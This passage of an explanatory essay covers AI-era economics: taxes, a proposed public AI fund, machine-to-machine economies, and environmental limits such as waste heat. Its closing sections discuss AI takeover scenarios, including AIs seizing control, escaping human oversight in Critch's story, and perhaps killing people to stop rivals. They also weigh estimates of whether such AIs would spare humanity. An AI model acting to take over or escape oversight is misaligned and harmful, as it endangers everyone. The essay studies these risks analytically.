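A government could instead give people cash and let them decide whether to buy shares, which is simpler if the only aim is to prevent poverty. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why a government might not do this. First, people who grew up living on wages might save too little. Second, a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors, and can vote all its shares together. Third, widespread ownership may protect everyone by making it harder for a few rich people to use their machines to gain political power. The third reason is the most persuasive, because a person deciding whether to buy shares has little incentive to consider everyone else's safety.

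### What governments would tax

Rich countries now get most of their tax revenue from people's work. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes how this might change in two stages. In the first, machines do nearly all the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also consume a growing share of output, for example by building more AI systems.

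| | Taxes on labor | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role |
| First stage | None | Main role | Supporting role |
| Second stage | None | None | Main role |

Labor taxes lose their role because labor's share of income shrinks. Let α (alpha) be capital's share of income, and ε (epsilon) the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1 percent more of their pay. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

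(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, the tax can raise at most 46 percent of output. If capital receives 90 percent, the maximum is less than 10 percent. In an economy ten times as large, this smaller share would still be about twice as much money as before, but most income would go to owners and the tax would not apply to it.

A consumption tax applies to spending, whatever the source of the money. With a tax of 25 percent, $1 million buys $800,000 worth of goods, whether the buyer earned the money, inherited it or received it in dividends. The rate is the same whether the buyer spends the money now or in 20 years, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. A tax on investment returns does discourage saving, so Korinek and Lockwood give it only a secondary role in the first stage. In their model of an economy without labor, a very high consumption tax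 that paid for equal transfers to everyone could make people's consumption nearly equal without slowing growth.

In practice, consumption taxes could not go nearly that high, because people would evade them, trade on black markets or make more things at home. But funding a government of today's size would not require an extreme rate. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes.

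The same reasoning applies to proposals for taxing AI directly. A tax on a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaning service is a consumption tax if only the final customer pays it. A tax on chips or factory robots makes investment more expensive, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for the second stage.

By then, consumption taxes would miss most of the output. Suppose an owner's companies earn $100 billion in a year, and the owner spends $100 million on personal consumption and reinvests the rest. A 50 percent consumption tax would raise $50 million, or 0.05 percent of the earnings. The government would have to tax the capital instead. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the tax rate to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

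In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4 percent a year. Say machines worth 100 units grow to 130 by the end of the year. A 4 percent tax gives people 5.2 units and leaves 124.8 to keep growing, so people's income rises almost 25 percent a year. A 20 percent tax would give them 26 units in the first year but leave only 104. People would receive more under the higher tax for about nine years, and less after that.

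The best tax rate is higher if extra consumption quickly loses its value, because people who will be very rich later would then gain little from delaying consumption. Korinek and Lockwood give an example in which capital grows 20 percent a year before tax and the best rate is about 11 percent. Governments could build on existing corporate taxes, but these would need major changes because companies can now deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which leaves much of the ordinary return on investment untaxed.

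### Capital that can leave and land that cannot

The harvesting model has only one government, so owners can't move their capital elsewhere. But real owners could build their next data center in a country with lower taxes, which is why Trammell and Patel recommended a worldwide tax on capital. The closest thing so far is a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. Under pressure from the United States, they later exempted American companies, including most of the leading AI companies, from its main rules.

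Consumption taxes are harder to escape, because the buyer would have to move or shop abroad. Owning shares also gives some protection. As Trammell and Ho point out, a fund or a citizen who owns part of a company receives dividends wherever the company moves, while a basic income depends on being able to tax the company. But the shares could lose much of their value if the founders started a new company abroad and put their best work into it.

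Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and economists have favored taxing it since Henry George made the case in 1879. If a field rents for $1,000 a year and the government takes $800, the amount of land stays the same. The landlord can't pass the tax on, because the tenant was already paying as much as the field was worth. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum and satellite orbits.

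The main limit of taxing land and other natural resources is how little revenue it could raise today. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so taxing away all income from natural resources would raise about $6 trillion, or $730 for each person on Earth. Governments already collect some of this income, particularly from oil. It is also hard to separate the value of land from the value of what people have built on it, and a tax on mineral deposits could discourage companies from looking for new ones. Land taxes would become much more useful if machines became so plentiful that land was the main constraint on growth.

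Monopoly profits are another attractive target for taxes. A monopolist would still do business if it earned somewhat less, so in principle a government could tax the excess without reducing output. But the excess is hard to identify. A company that earns 40 percent a year might have no real competitors, or it might be the one success among ten risky ventures that investors funded only in the hope of such a return.

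### A public stake in AI companies

The most ambitious American proposal would take shares instead of cash. On June 18, 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would give the public half of the country's largest AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reported that it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American $1,000 a year out of a 5 percent dividend.

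The payment depends largely on which companies the fund includes. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading, November 19, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI is still private and most recently sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At these valuations, the three total $4.95 trillion, although much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites. The table shows what different funds could pay if they distributed 5 percent of their value each year among 340 million Americans or 8.2 billion people worldwide.

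| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX | $2.5 trillion | $124 billion | $360 | $15 |
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $43 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $88 billion | $4.4 billion | $13 | $0.53 |

Sanders's arithmetic is correct for a $7 trillion fund, but that requires companies worth $14 trillion, nearly three times the combined value of these three. None of the payments would come close to replacing a wage. For a half stake in the three companies to pay each American $12,000 a year, their value would have to rise about 33-fold. That would take about 13 years if the fund grew by 30 percent a year after its payouts.

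The source of cash in the meantime is also unclear. AI companies are spending heavily on computing, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments alone at roughly $900 billion over many years. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund could pay people only by selling shares. To raise $124 billion a year, it would have to sell slightly more stock annually than Anthropic sold in its record-breaking offering and the accompanying private sale combined. A fund that sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year would have half left after about 14 years.

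### The case against the Sanders bill

AI stocks are risky to rely on. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.91 on the second, so a fund that owned half the company would have lost about $200 billion on paper. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless see public shareholdings as a kind of insurance, because the shares should pay well if AI replaces workers. If AI disappoints, the shares do badly but people still have their jobs.

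This is a good argument for owning shares in general, but a weaker one for owning shares only in AI developers. Competition could make AI so cheap that its developers earned little, while the profits went to chipmakers, landowners or the businesses that used AI to replace their staff. People would then lose their wages without gaining much from the fund. An index fund of companies around the world would be better insurance.

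Critics also worry about conflicts of interest. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with such a large stake would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. It might bail them out, protect them from new competitors, or regulate them less strictly. A safety rule that lowered the companies' value by 10 percent would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion and reduce each American's yearly payment by about $100.

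Governments already have a milder form of this conflict, because they tax the profits of companies they regulate. Public ownership could also make companies more careful, since a dangerous product harms the public but may not harm a private shareholder. The commission could use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, Newsday reported. Whether it did would depend on its members, and a president who filled it with allies would gain great influence over the country's most powerful technology companies. Norway avoids much of this problem by investing its fund entirely abroad and owning no more than 10 percent of any listed company's voting shares, but an American fund set up to own American AI companies could not do the same.

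The most serious economic objection to the bill may be its effect on new companies. Korinek and Lockwood note that a surprise tax on existing wealth is efficient in theory, because people can't undo investments they have already made. But the bill would also apply to any company that later passed the sales threshold. A company worth $5 billion could therefore lose half its shares if its sales rose from $199 million to $201 million. Its founders might hold back sales, split the company in two or start it in another country. A tax that rose gradually with a company's size would avoid this jump.

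In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said he thought the American people liked the idea, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about it. A sponsor's impression is weak evidence of public support. Interest in a national fund extends beyond the left. President Trump has talked about creating an American sovereign wealth fund, and in February 2025 he ordered officials to draw up a plan for one. Later that year his administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants the government had already promised. These steps show that a Republican administration will accept some public ownership, but they fall far short of a payment to every citizen.

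### What companies have promised

Companies could also commit in advance. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a legally binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large relative to world economic output. Signing would cost little while such profits seemed unlikely, and the company would owe payments only when it could easily afford them.

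Suppose a company promised to share 20 percent of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output (about $1.2 trillion today). If it earned $2.2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion, or about $24 for each person on Earth. If ten companies earned $1 trillion each, none would owe anything, though their combined profits would be far larger. A lower threshold would help but would make companies less willing to sign. A company might also avoid paying by moving profits into a subsidiary that the promise did not cover.

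No major AI company appears to have adopted a binding scheme of this kind. OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its investors' profits, and the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025 and instead gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company. The nonprofit can now benefit even if profits are much smaller, but it has given up its claim to nearly all the profits if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable.

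Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value, to about $17.5 trillion, would allow five additions and bring the fund's stake to 15 percent. Paying out 5 percent of that stake each year would provide about $131 billion, or $16 per person on Earth.

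The plan still needed stockholders' approval in late October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that neither the recipients nor the fund's governance had been settled. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, and raises the possibility of helping workers whom AI displaces. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

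Anthropic would own the fund outright, through a limited liability company instead of a charity, so that it could choose between different kinds of giving. Recipients would have no say in additions to the fund. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. Zinner notes that the existing trustees choose new ones. This arrangement might protect the fund from investors who wanted to keep the money, but it makes the fund more like philanthropy than universal basic capital.

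Personal pledges would add much more than the fund. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Their pledges, employees' pledges and the new fund together come to roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). At the November 19 price, that would be about $350 billion, which is very large for philanthropy but would cover Sanders's $1,000 payments for only one year.

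### People in other countries

Most of these schemes would pay only the people of one country. Under the Sanders bill, workers abroad who lost their jobs to American robots would receive nothing, and they cannot vote in American elections. Their own governments could create funds, as 67 countries have, according to the bill, but the poorest governments would have little money to put into them.

A poor country could tax the AI services its people buy, even if the company selling them had no office there. If its residents spent $1 billion a year on AI, a 20 percent tax would raise up to $200 million. But residents would probably pay much of that themselves through higher prices, so the tax would mostly move money within the country.

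Sharing between countries now depends mainly on foreign aid. In 2024 rich countries gave about $210 billion, roughly 0.33 percent of their national income and less than half of the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. Several of the largest donors have cut their aid since then. But if rich countries' output rose tenfold, giving the same small fraction of it as in 2024 would raise aid to about $2.1 trillion a year. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who now live in extreme poverty, that would be about $2,600 each, more than twice the World Bank's poverty line.

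Rich countries could therefore end extreme poverty without any new kind of fund or tax, if growth were fast enough and food and rent did not become much more expensive. But past growth has not made them more generous. They have repeatedly endorsed the 0.7 percent target since 1970, and although their incomes per person have more than doubled since then, only a handful have ever met it.

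## Harm to people as a side effect of growth

Growth can harm people even when nobody means it to. Suppose a factory owner saves $10 million a year by dumping waste in a river, and this costs the 100,000 people downstream $300 each, or $30 million in total. Laws and prices prevent many such harms today, but these protections might fail in an economy that grew many times faster and in which machines worked mainly for other machines.

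### Machines that produce for other machines

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to soccer practice. The company replaces its workers and then its chief executive with machines to raise profits. Investment funds run by algorithms buy its shares, and its batteries now go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep opening mines and building factories without any person benefiting.

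Alexander doubts this idea because people fund the first companies, so a chain of companies that own other companies should always end with human shareholders. A steelmaker and a maker of mining robots could in theory trade only with each other and expand forever, but nobody would have a reason to fund them, so this would have to happen by accident. Human owners could also lose influence gradually. If 100 layers of companies stood between a mine and its human owners, and each layer passed on 99 percent of the owners' wishes that reached it, only about 37 percent would reach the mine.

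In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. In his scenario, companies managed by AI make deals faster than those that wait for people, so the rest have to adopt AI management too. Workers get generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. But the companies trade more and more with each other, and even their boards lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people want to stop the companies, everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, then slowly run out. Critch tells several versions of the story, with managers automated first in one and engineers in another, because he thinks competition would lead to the same result either way.

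The story's weak point is the step from fast production to a water shortage. An AI manager that served its shareholders well would treat such a shortage as an emergency, and competition would not necessarily prevent it from looking after them. If two companies of equal size earned 30 percent a year, and one paid 1 percent of its returns to people while the other reinvested everything, the first would be only about 11 percent smaller after 50 years. The story is more plausible if boards tell their AI managers to stop asking for approval and small errors in the managers' goals then go uncorrected for years.

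*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how uploaded minds competing for work might hire specialized software to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their own lives. Minds that insisted on doing these things themselves would fall behind. Eventually, a rich and advanced society might have no conscious minds left, with "nobody there to benefit from it." Bostrom does not predict this, but sees no strong reason to rule it out. In his view, it would be a catastrophe because no conscious being, human or machine, would remain.

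### Whether an economy needs human customers

Many people doubt that such economies are possible, because companies need customers. Imas tests this objection in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants no more than 10 of each per day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing, so the owners buy only 200 of the 10,000 units the machines could produce each day. In a numerical version, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent and output falls by almost half.

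Weak demand reverses growth only if the owners can't think of anything else to buy and don't invest what they save. Imas considers those conditions too extreme and expects weak demand to slow growth instead.

Companies that automate could reduce each other's sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an industry whose sales fall as its companies automate, because workers spend a larger share of their income on its products than owners do. Suppose a worker spent $30,000 a year, split evenly among 100 similar companies, and stopped when one of them replaced her. That company would lose only $300 in sales, so it would gain even if replacing her saved only $1,000. The other 99 companies would lose $29,700 in total.

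Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that AGI would not cause a general shortage of demand, because everything companies sell becomes income for someone and prices fall until the goods sell. It adds that the owners of AI could not earn billions from selling huge quantities of goods unless most people could afford them. This is convincing for consumer goods, but companies could also earn billions by selling chips and robots to each other.

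Machines can take the place of human customers. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, calls it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats both people and machines as entities that supply labor and use up output to maintain themselves and multiply. In this sense, a robot that needs electricity and spare parts is a customer, whether or not it is conscious.

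The expansion would also need funding, some of which now comes from workers' savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which savings from machine income are enough to fund further automation. If the owners of machines save 30 units a year and further automation costs 40, workers' savings have to cover the other 10. If the owners later save 60 and automation costs 50, it can continue without workers' savings. Wages may still be rising at that point, so workers are not necessarily poor.

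Trade between machines can also serve people. Steelmakers already sell mostly to other companies, and the steel ends up in cars and refrigerators. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes a fully automated economy whose goal is to maximize what people consume, weighted by the prices they pay. An engine has value in this economy only because people buy cars. Two companies that used up scarce land to make steel and robots only for each other would run at a loss. But the rich would have more influence than the poor, and the protection against production that doesn't serve people would disappear if purchases by machines counted as much as purchases by people.

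### Competition for land and food

Korinek thinks an economy that did not need people would endanger them mainly by competing with them for scarce resources such as land and energy. Highly productive machines can leave people with more than they would have without the machines, but only until the machines are so numerous that they need the land and energy that people use.

An acre of good Iowa farmland grows about 200 bushels of corn a year, worth roughly $850. Solar panels on the same acre can produce about 400 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $12,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Panels cost far more than seed, so the gap in profit is much smaller, but solar developers often offer several times the rent that farmers pay. Solar farms still cover well under 1 percent of American farmland, too little to affect food prices noticeably. If machines' demand for power kept doubling, landowners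 would become rich, while tenant farmers would lose their fields and everyone else would pay more for food.

Fuel has already competed with food in this way. American law requires fuel companies to blend biofuel, mostly ethanol made from corn, into gasoline. The economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that this used about 5 percent of the calories in the world's main crops and raised those crops' prices by 20 to 30 percent. Poor families abroad paid more for food because of a policy meant to help American farmers and reduce oil imports. Similarly, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because sheep farmers would pay more for the land.

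### Electricity prices near data centers

AI already competes with households for electricity. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their use has recently grown by about 15 percent a year.

The clearest effect on prices is in PJM, a grid that serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and includes the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the year after, then reached a cap of about $330 in each of the next two auctions. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the three higher-priced auctions without existing and expected data centers, and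 attributed about $23 billion to them, nearly half of the total cost. That is about $115 a year for each person in the region, although businesses pay much of it directly.

Data centers don't raise electricity prices everywhere. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory comparison of American states between 2019 and 2024 found that average inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall where electricity use grew fastest. The grid has large fixed costs, and higher sales spread them over more units of electricity. This is consistent with price increases elsewhere if new demand lowers prices while there is spare capacity and raises them once capacity runs short. The Berkeley data also end before PJM's higher auction prices took effect in June 2025. With much faster growth, shortages would probably be more common, because a data center takes less time to build than most power plants and transmission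 lines.

### Pollution

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment even if AI made production cleaner. They point to the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to produce and consume more. At 30 percent growth a year, output rises nearly 14-fold in a decade. If pollution per unit of output fell by half over that decade, total pollution would still be about seven times as high. Pollution per unit would have to fall by about 93 percent to keep the total steady.

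American power plants now emit over 90 percent less sulfur dioxide than they did in 1990, but that reduction took about three decades. Better technology could make similar cuts faster, provided someone required companies to use it.

Companies in a hurry may also build first and deal with the rules later. In Memphis, xAI powered its first large data center partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. The company said temporary turbines did not need permits, while environmental groups said they did. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones started running.

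Critch's example of oxygen is much less plausible than examples involving water or farmland. Burning all the coal in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of world resources would use up only 3 to 4 percent of atmospheric oxygen, and the carbon dioxide would do enormous damage long before then.

### Waste heat

Waste heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however clean its source. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, people use 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of 5.47 million exajoules a year. The planet reflects about 30 percent of this and absorbs the rest, roughly 121,000 terawatts. One percent of the absorbed sunlight is about 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times current energy use. Energy use would reach this level in about 16 years if it grew by 30 percent a year, or in about 139 years if it grew by 3 percent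 a year.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming. If waste heat equals a fraction q of the sunlight absorbed, the temperature rises by

T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

where T is the average surface temperature, about 288 kelvins (15°C). The fourth root appears because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Warming |
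|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Same | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 1% | 60 times | 16 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 600 times | 24 | 7°C |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 33 | 54°C |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as extra water vapor in the air, that could more than double the warming. At 1 percent, the added heat would be about 2.4 watts per square meter. Balbi and Lingam put the effect of human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts and that of today's waste heat at only 0.04. After 16 years of such growth, waste heat would be nearly as large a problem as greenhouse gases are today, and eight or nine years after that it would be a disaster.

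Energy use might grow more slowly than output. If output grew by 30 percent a year but the energy needed per unit of output fell by 5 percent a year, reaching 1 percent would take about 19 years instead of 16. The fuel matters more, because at 1,200 terawatts the coal in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate would last only about 15 years. The example therefore depends on fusion or on power beamed down from space.

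Solar power adds much less heat if it uses sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Sunlight that hits dark ocean water becomes heat whether or not a panel first turns some of it into electricity. Panels in bright deserts add more heat because they absorb light that the sand would have reflected. If a square meter of desert receives an average of 250 watts of sunlight, and sand reflects 35 percent of it while a panel reflects 10 percent, the panel absorbs about 62 extra watts. At 20 percent efficiency, it produces 50 watts of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would release 125 watts to produce the same 50, so dark panels in a bright desert can add about half as much heat as fusion does.

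### What human growth did to other species

Other species have already lived through an explosion of growth by a more capable one. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated the total weight of the world's mammals:

| Group | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 million tons | 58% |
| People | 390 million tons | 36% |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 million tons | 4% |
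| Wild land mammals | 20 million tons | 2% |

In later work, the same group estimated that wild mammals in 1850 weighed about as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the human and domestic total has risen more than fivefold. Some of the losses were deliberate, as with whaling, but much of the damage to land animals was a side effect of people making fields and pasture. Farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land.

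The species that gained most were those people wanted to eat, such as cattle, pigs and chickens, but their numbers are little evidence of how well they live. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, and birds raised for meat usually live about six weeks. Breeders have made them grow so fast that more than a quarter of the 51,000 birds in a British study by Toby Knowles and colleagues had trouble walking. Many pet dogs and cats are much better off, with regular food and medical care. Rats and pigeons have spread by living on what people leave behind, though people often try to get rid of them.

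This suggests that being useful to a more powerful group would not guarantee people a good life. It also shows that one group can destroy another's home with little or no ill will, since few farmers who cleared forests had anything against the animals living there.

The comparison with wild animals fails in important ways, however. People own nearly all the land and machines, write the laws, and can sue and vote to protect their interests. They also design the AIs and can test them, whereas no wild animal had any influence over what humans wanted. These advantages are enormous at the start, but they would fade if people lost control of the machines or could no longer enforce their laws.

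Most people depend on the economy for food, which makes them more vulnerable than wild animals in one respect. A rise in the price of grain, for example, can harm people without affecting a deer in a remote forest.

### Pricing the harm or moving the growth

As long as people control the law, they can make companies pay for the harm they cause. A $30 million tax on the factory that dumps its waste in the river would make dumping cost more than it saves. O'Neill and colleagues favor caps on total resource use, which would keep efficiency gains from increasing total consumption. Korinek's options for protecting people include a regular subsistence income, certain property rights reserved for humans, and steering technology in a less harmful direction. Korinek and Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that, under plausible conditions,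 governments could compensate the losers with taxes that do not distort the economy.

Ohio has already done something like this for electricity. Since 2025, new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, so that other customers do not pay for unused power lines.

A limit on waste heat would still allow a great deal of growth. If governments capped energy use at 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the cap would allow about 150 kilowatts for each person now alive, compared with 2.4 today. It would limit the number of machines on Earth long before it limited people's living standards.

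Speed is the main difficulty. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. That was quick for a treaty, and it is often cited as a success. But at 30 percent growth a year, output would rise 30-fold in those 13 years. Governments have done worse at limiting carbon dioxide emissions, which have risen by more than half since the first climate treaty was signed in 1992. A single country that refused to set limits could also attract the most polluting industries, although other countries could tax its exports.

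Growth could also move to places where it bothers fewer people. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could provide 100 times today's energy use. Their figure assumes about 500 watts of sunlight per square meter and would require panels that convert more than half of it. At a more typical 200 watts, panels that convert 20 percent would need to cover about 50 million square kilometers, equal to 14 percent of the oceans or a third of all land. The deserts are too small for that, and covering so much ocean would harm the life in it.

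Space has far more room for growth than Earth. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and heat from machines orbiting the Sun would not warm the planet unless the machines sent their power back to it. A large space economy would therefore give up almost nothing by leaving Earth to people, though AIs in control might not choose to do so.

The years before that would be the most dangerous, because the easiest places to build are on Earth, near existing roads, ports and power lines. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number about once a year with current physical technology. If their energy use doubled at the same rate and the power came from fusion, a robot industry that started by using as much energy as people do now would reach the 1 percent level in about six years. Before then, people would have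 to agree on limits or already be moving most new industry off the planet.

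## Whether AIs in control would leave people a share

If AI systems held power and did not share human aims, people could not make them limit pollution, pay taxes or move their factories off the planet. What people received would depend on the AIs' aims. One hopeful argument is that people need so little that sparing them would use almost none of the AIs' resources.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and everyone now alive could live on a minute part of that:

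| What people would have | Power in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to run 8 billion human bodies | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| As much energy as they use today | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 173,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The smallest figure assumes 100 watts per person and leaves out the energy lost in growing food. Even one trillionth of the Sun's output would be about 19 times as much energy as people use now. But AIs could keep people alive without preserving their present standard of living, or preserve that standard without giving them a share of later growth.

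Sparing people would also take time, because the AIs would have to build more carefully on Earth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year. A month's delay would therefore put about one part in 60 billion of those galaxies out of the AIs' reach.

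### Why a low cost is not a reason

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thinks people can't count on an AI to leave them sunlight just because they need so little of it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't miss but has no reason to hand over.

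The small size of a gift matters only to someone who already has some reason to give it. Arnault could give $77 to about 2.2 billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population, before he ran out of money. Likewise, an AI with no interest in people would have other uses for Earth's sunlight, however many stars it controlled.

Some readers objected that people would be asking to keep something they already had. A closer comparison might be a billionaire taking over a tiny company whose founder asks to keep the $77 a year it used to earn. Most people would find that request much harder to refuse, but only because they care about fairness, and an indifferent AI would not. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore refutes the argument from the size of the solar system, but it does not show that AIs would have no other reason to spare people.

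Some AIs might be content with very little energy. Yudkowsky replies that an AI that retired to the woods with one solar panel would earn its developer nothing, so the developer would build a more ambitious one. Soares (2023) adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs might want to get rid of people to keep them from building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, answers that AIs could guard against this by assigning several AI police officers to every person, which would take little energy compared with what the people themselves use.

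### Slight caring

If sparing people takes so few resources, AIs would need to care about them only slightly to do it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made this case in a comment on Soares's essay. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers and honoring gods they doubt exist. Christiano expects AIs to have similarly messy preferences, and sees many ways they might come to care a little about the civilization that made them. They learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well.

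Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the full set of human values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something a little like humans, but expects it to prefer an improved version. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If computers could run a mind on the same power, the sunlight that reaches Earth could support about a million simulated minds for each person now alive. An AI that slightly valued cheerful, human-like beings might replace people with simulated minds like that.

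Christiano replies that people who want to help someone usually ask what that person wants, and drop any plan the person would hate. An AI that had learned this habit would not replace people against their will. But it would have to learn to respect people's wishes, not just to like human company or approval. Human writing contains many examples of both, and of cruelty. Christiano also acknowledges that a slight preference against human survival could matter as much as a slight preference for it.

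Greenblatt gives estimates that he describes as very speculative. He puts the chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20 percent. That leaves a chance of about 70 percent that slight caring, or some outside reward for sparing people, would prevent mass death from the AIs' industrial growth. A small motive might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, or if they never got around to acting on it, just as many people would pay a cent to save a rare beetle but few ever do.

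These estimates depend heavily on the first number. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 percent, mainly because he thought developers who failed to prevent a takeover would probably also have failed to make AIs care about people in the right way. Nobody has seen an AI in a position to choose, so the evidence cannot settle the disagreement. Christiano's argument gives good reason to doubt that extinction would be nearly certain, but little reason to be confident that people would survive.

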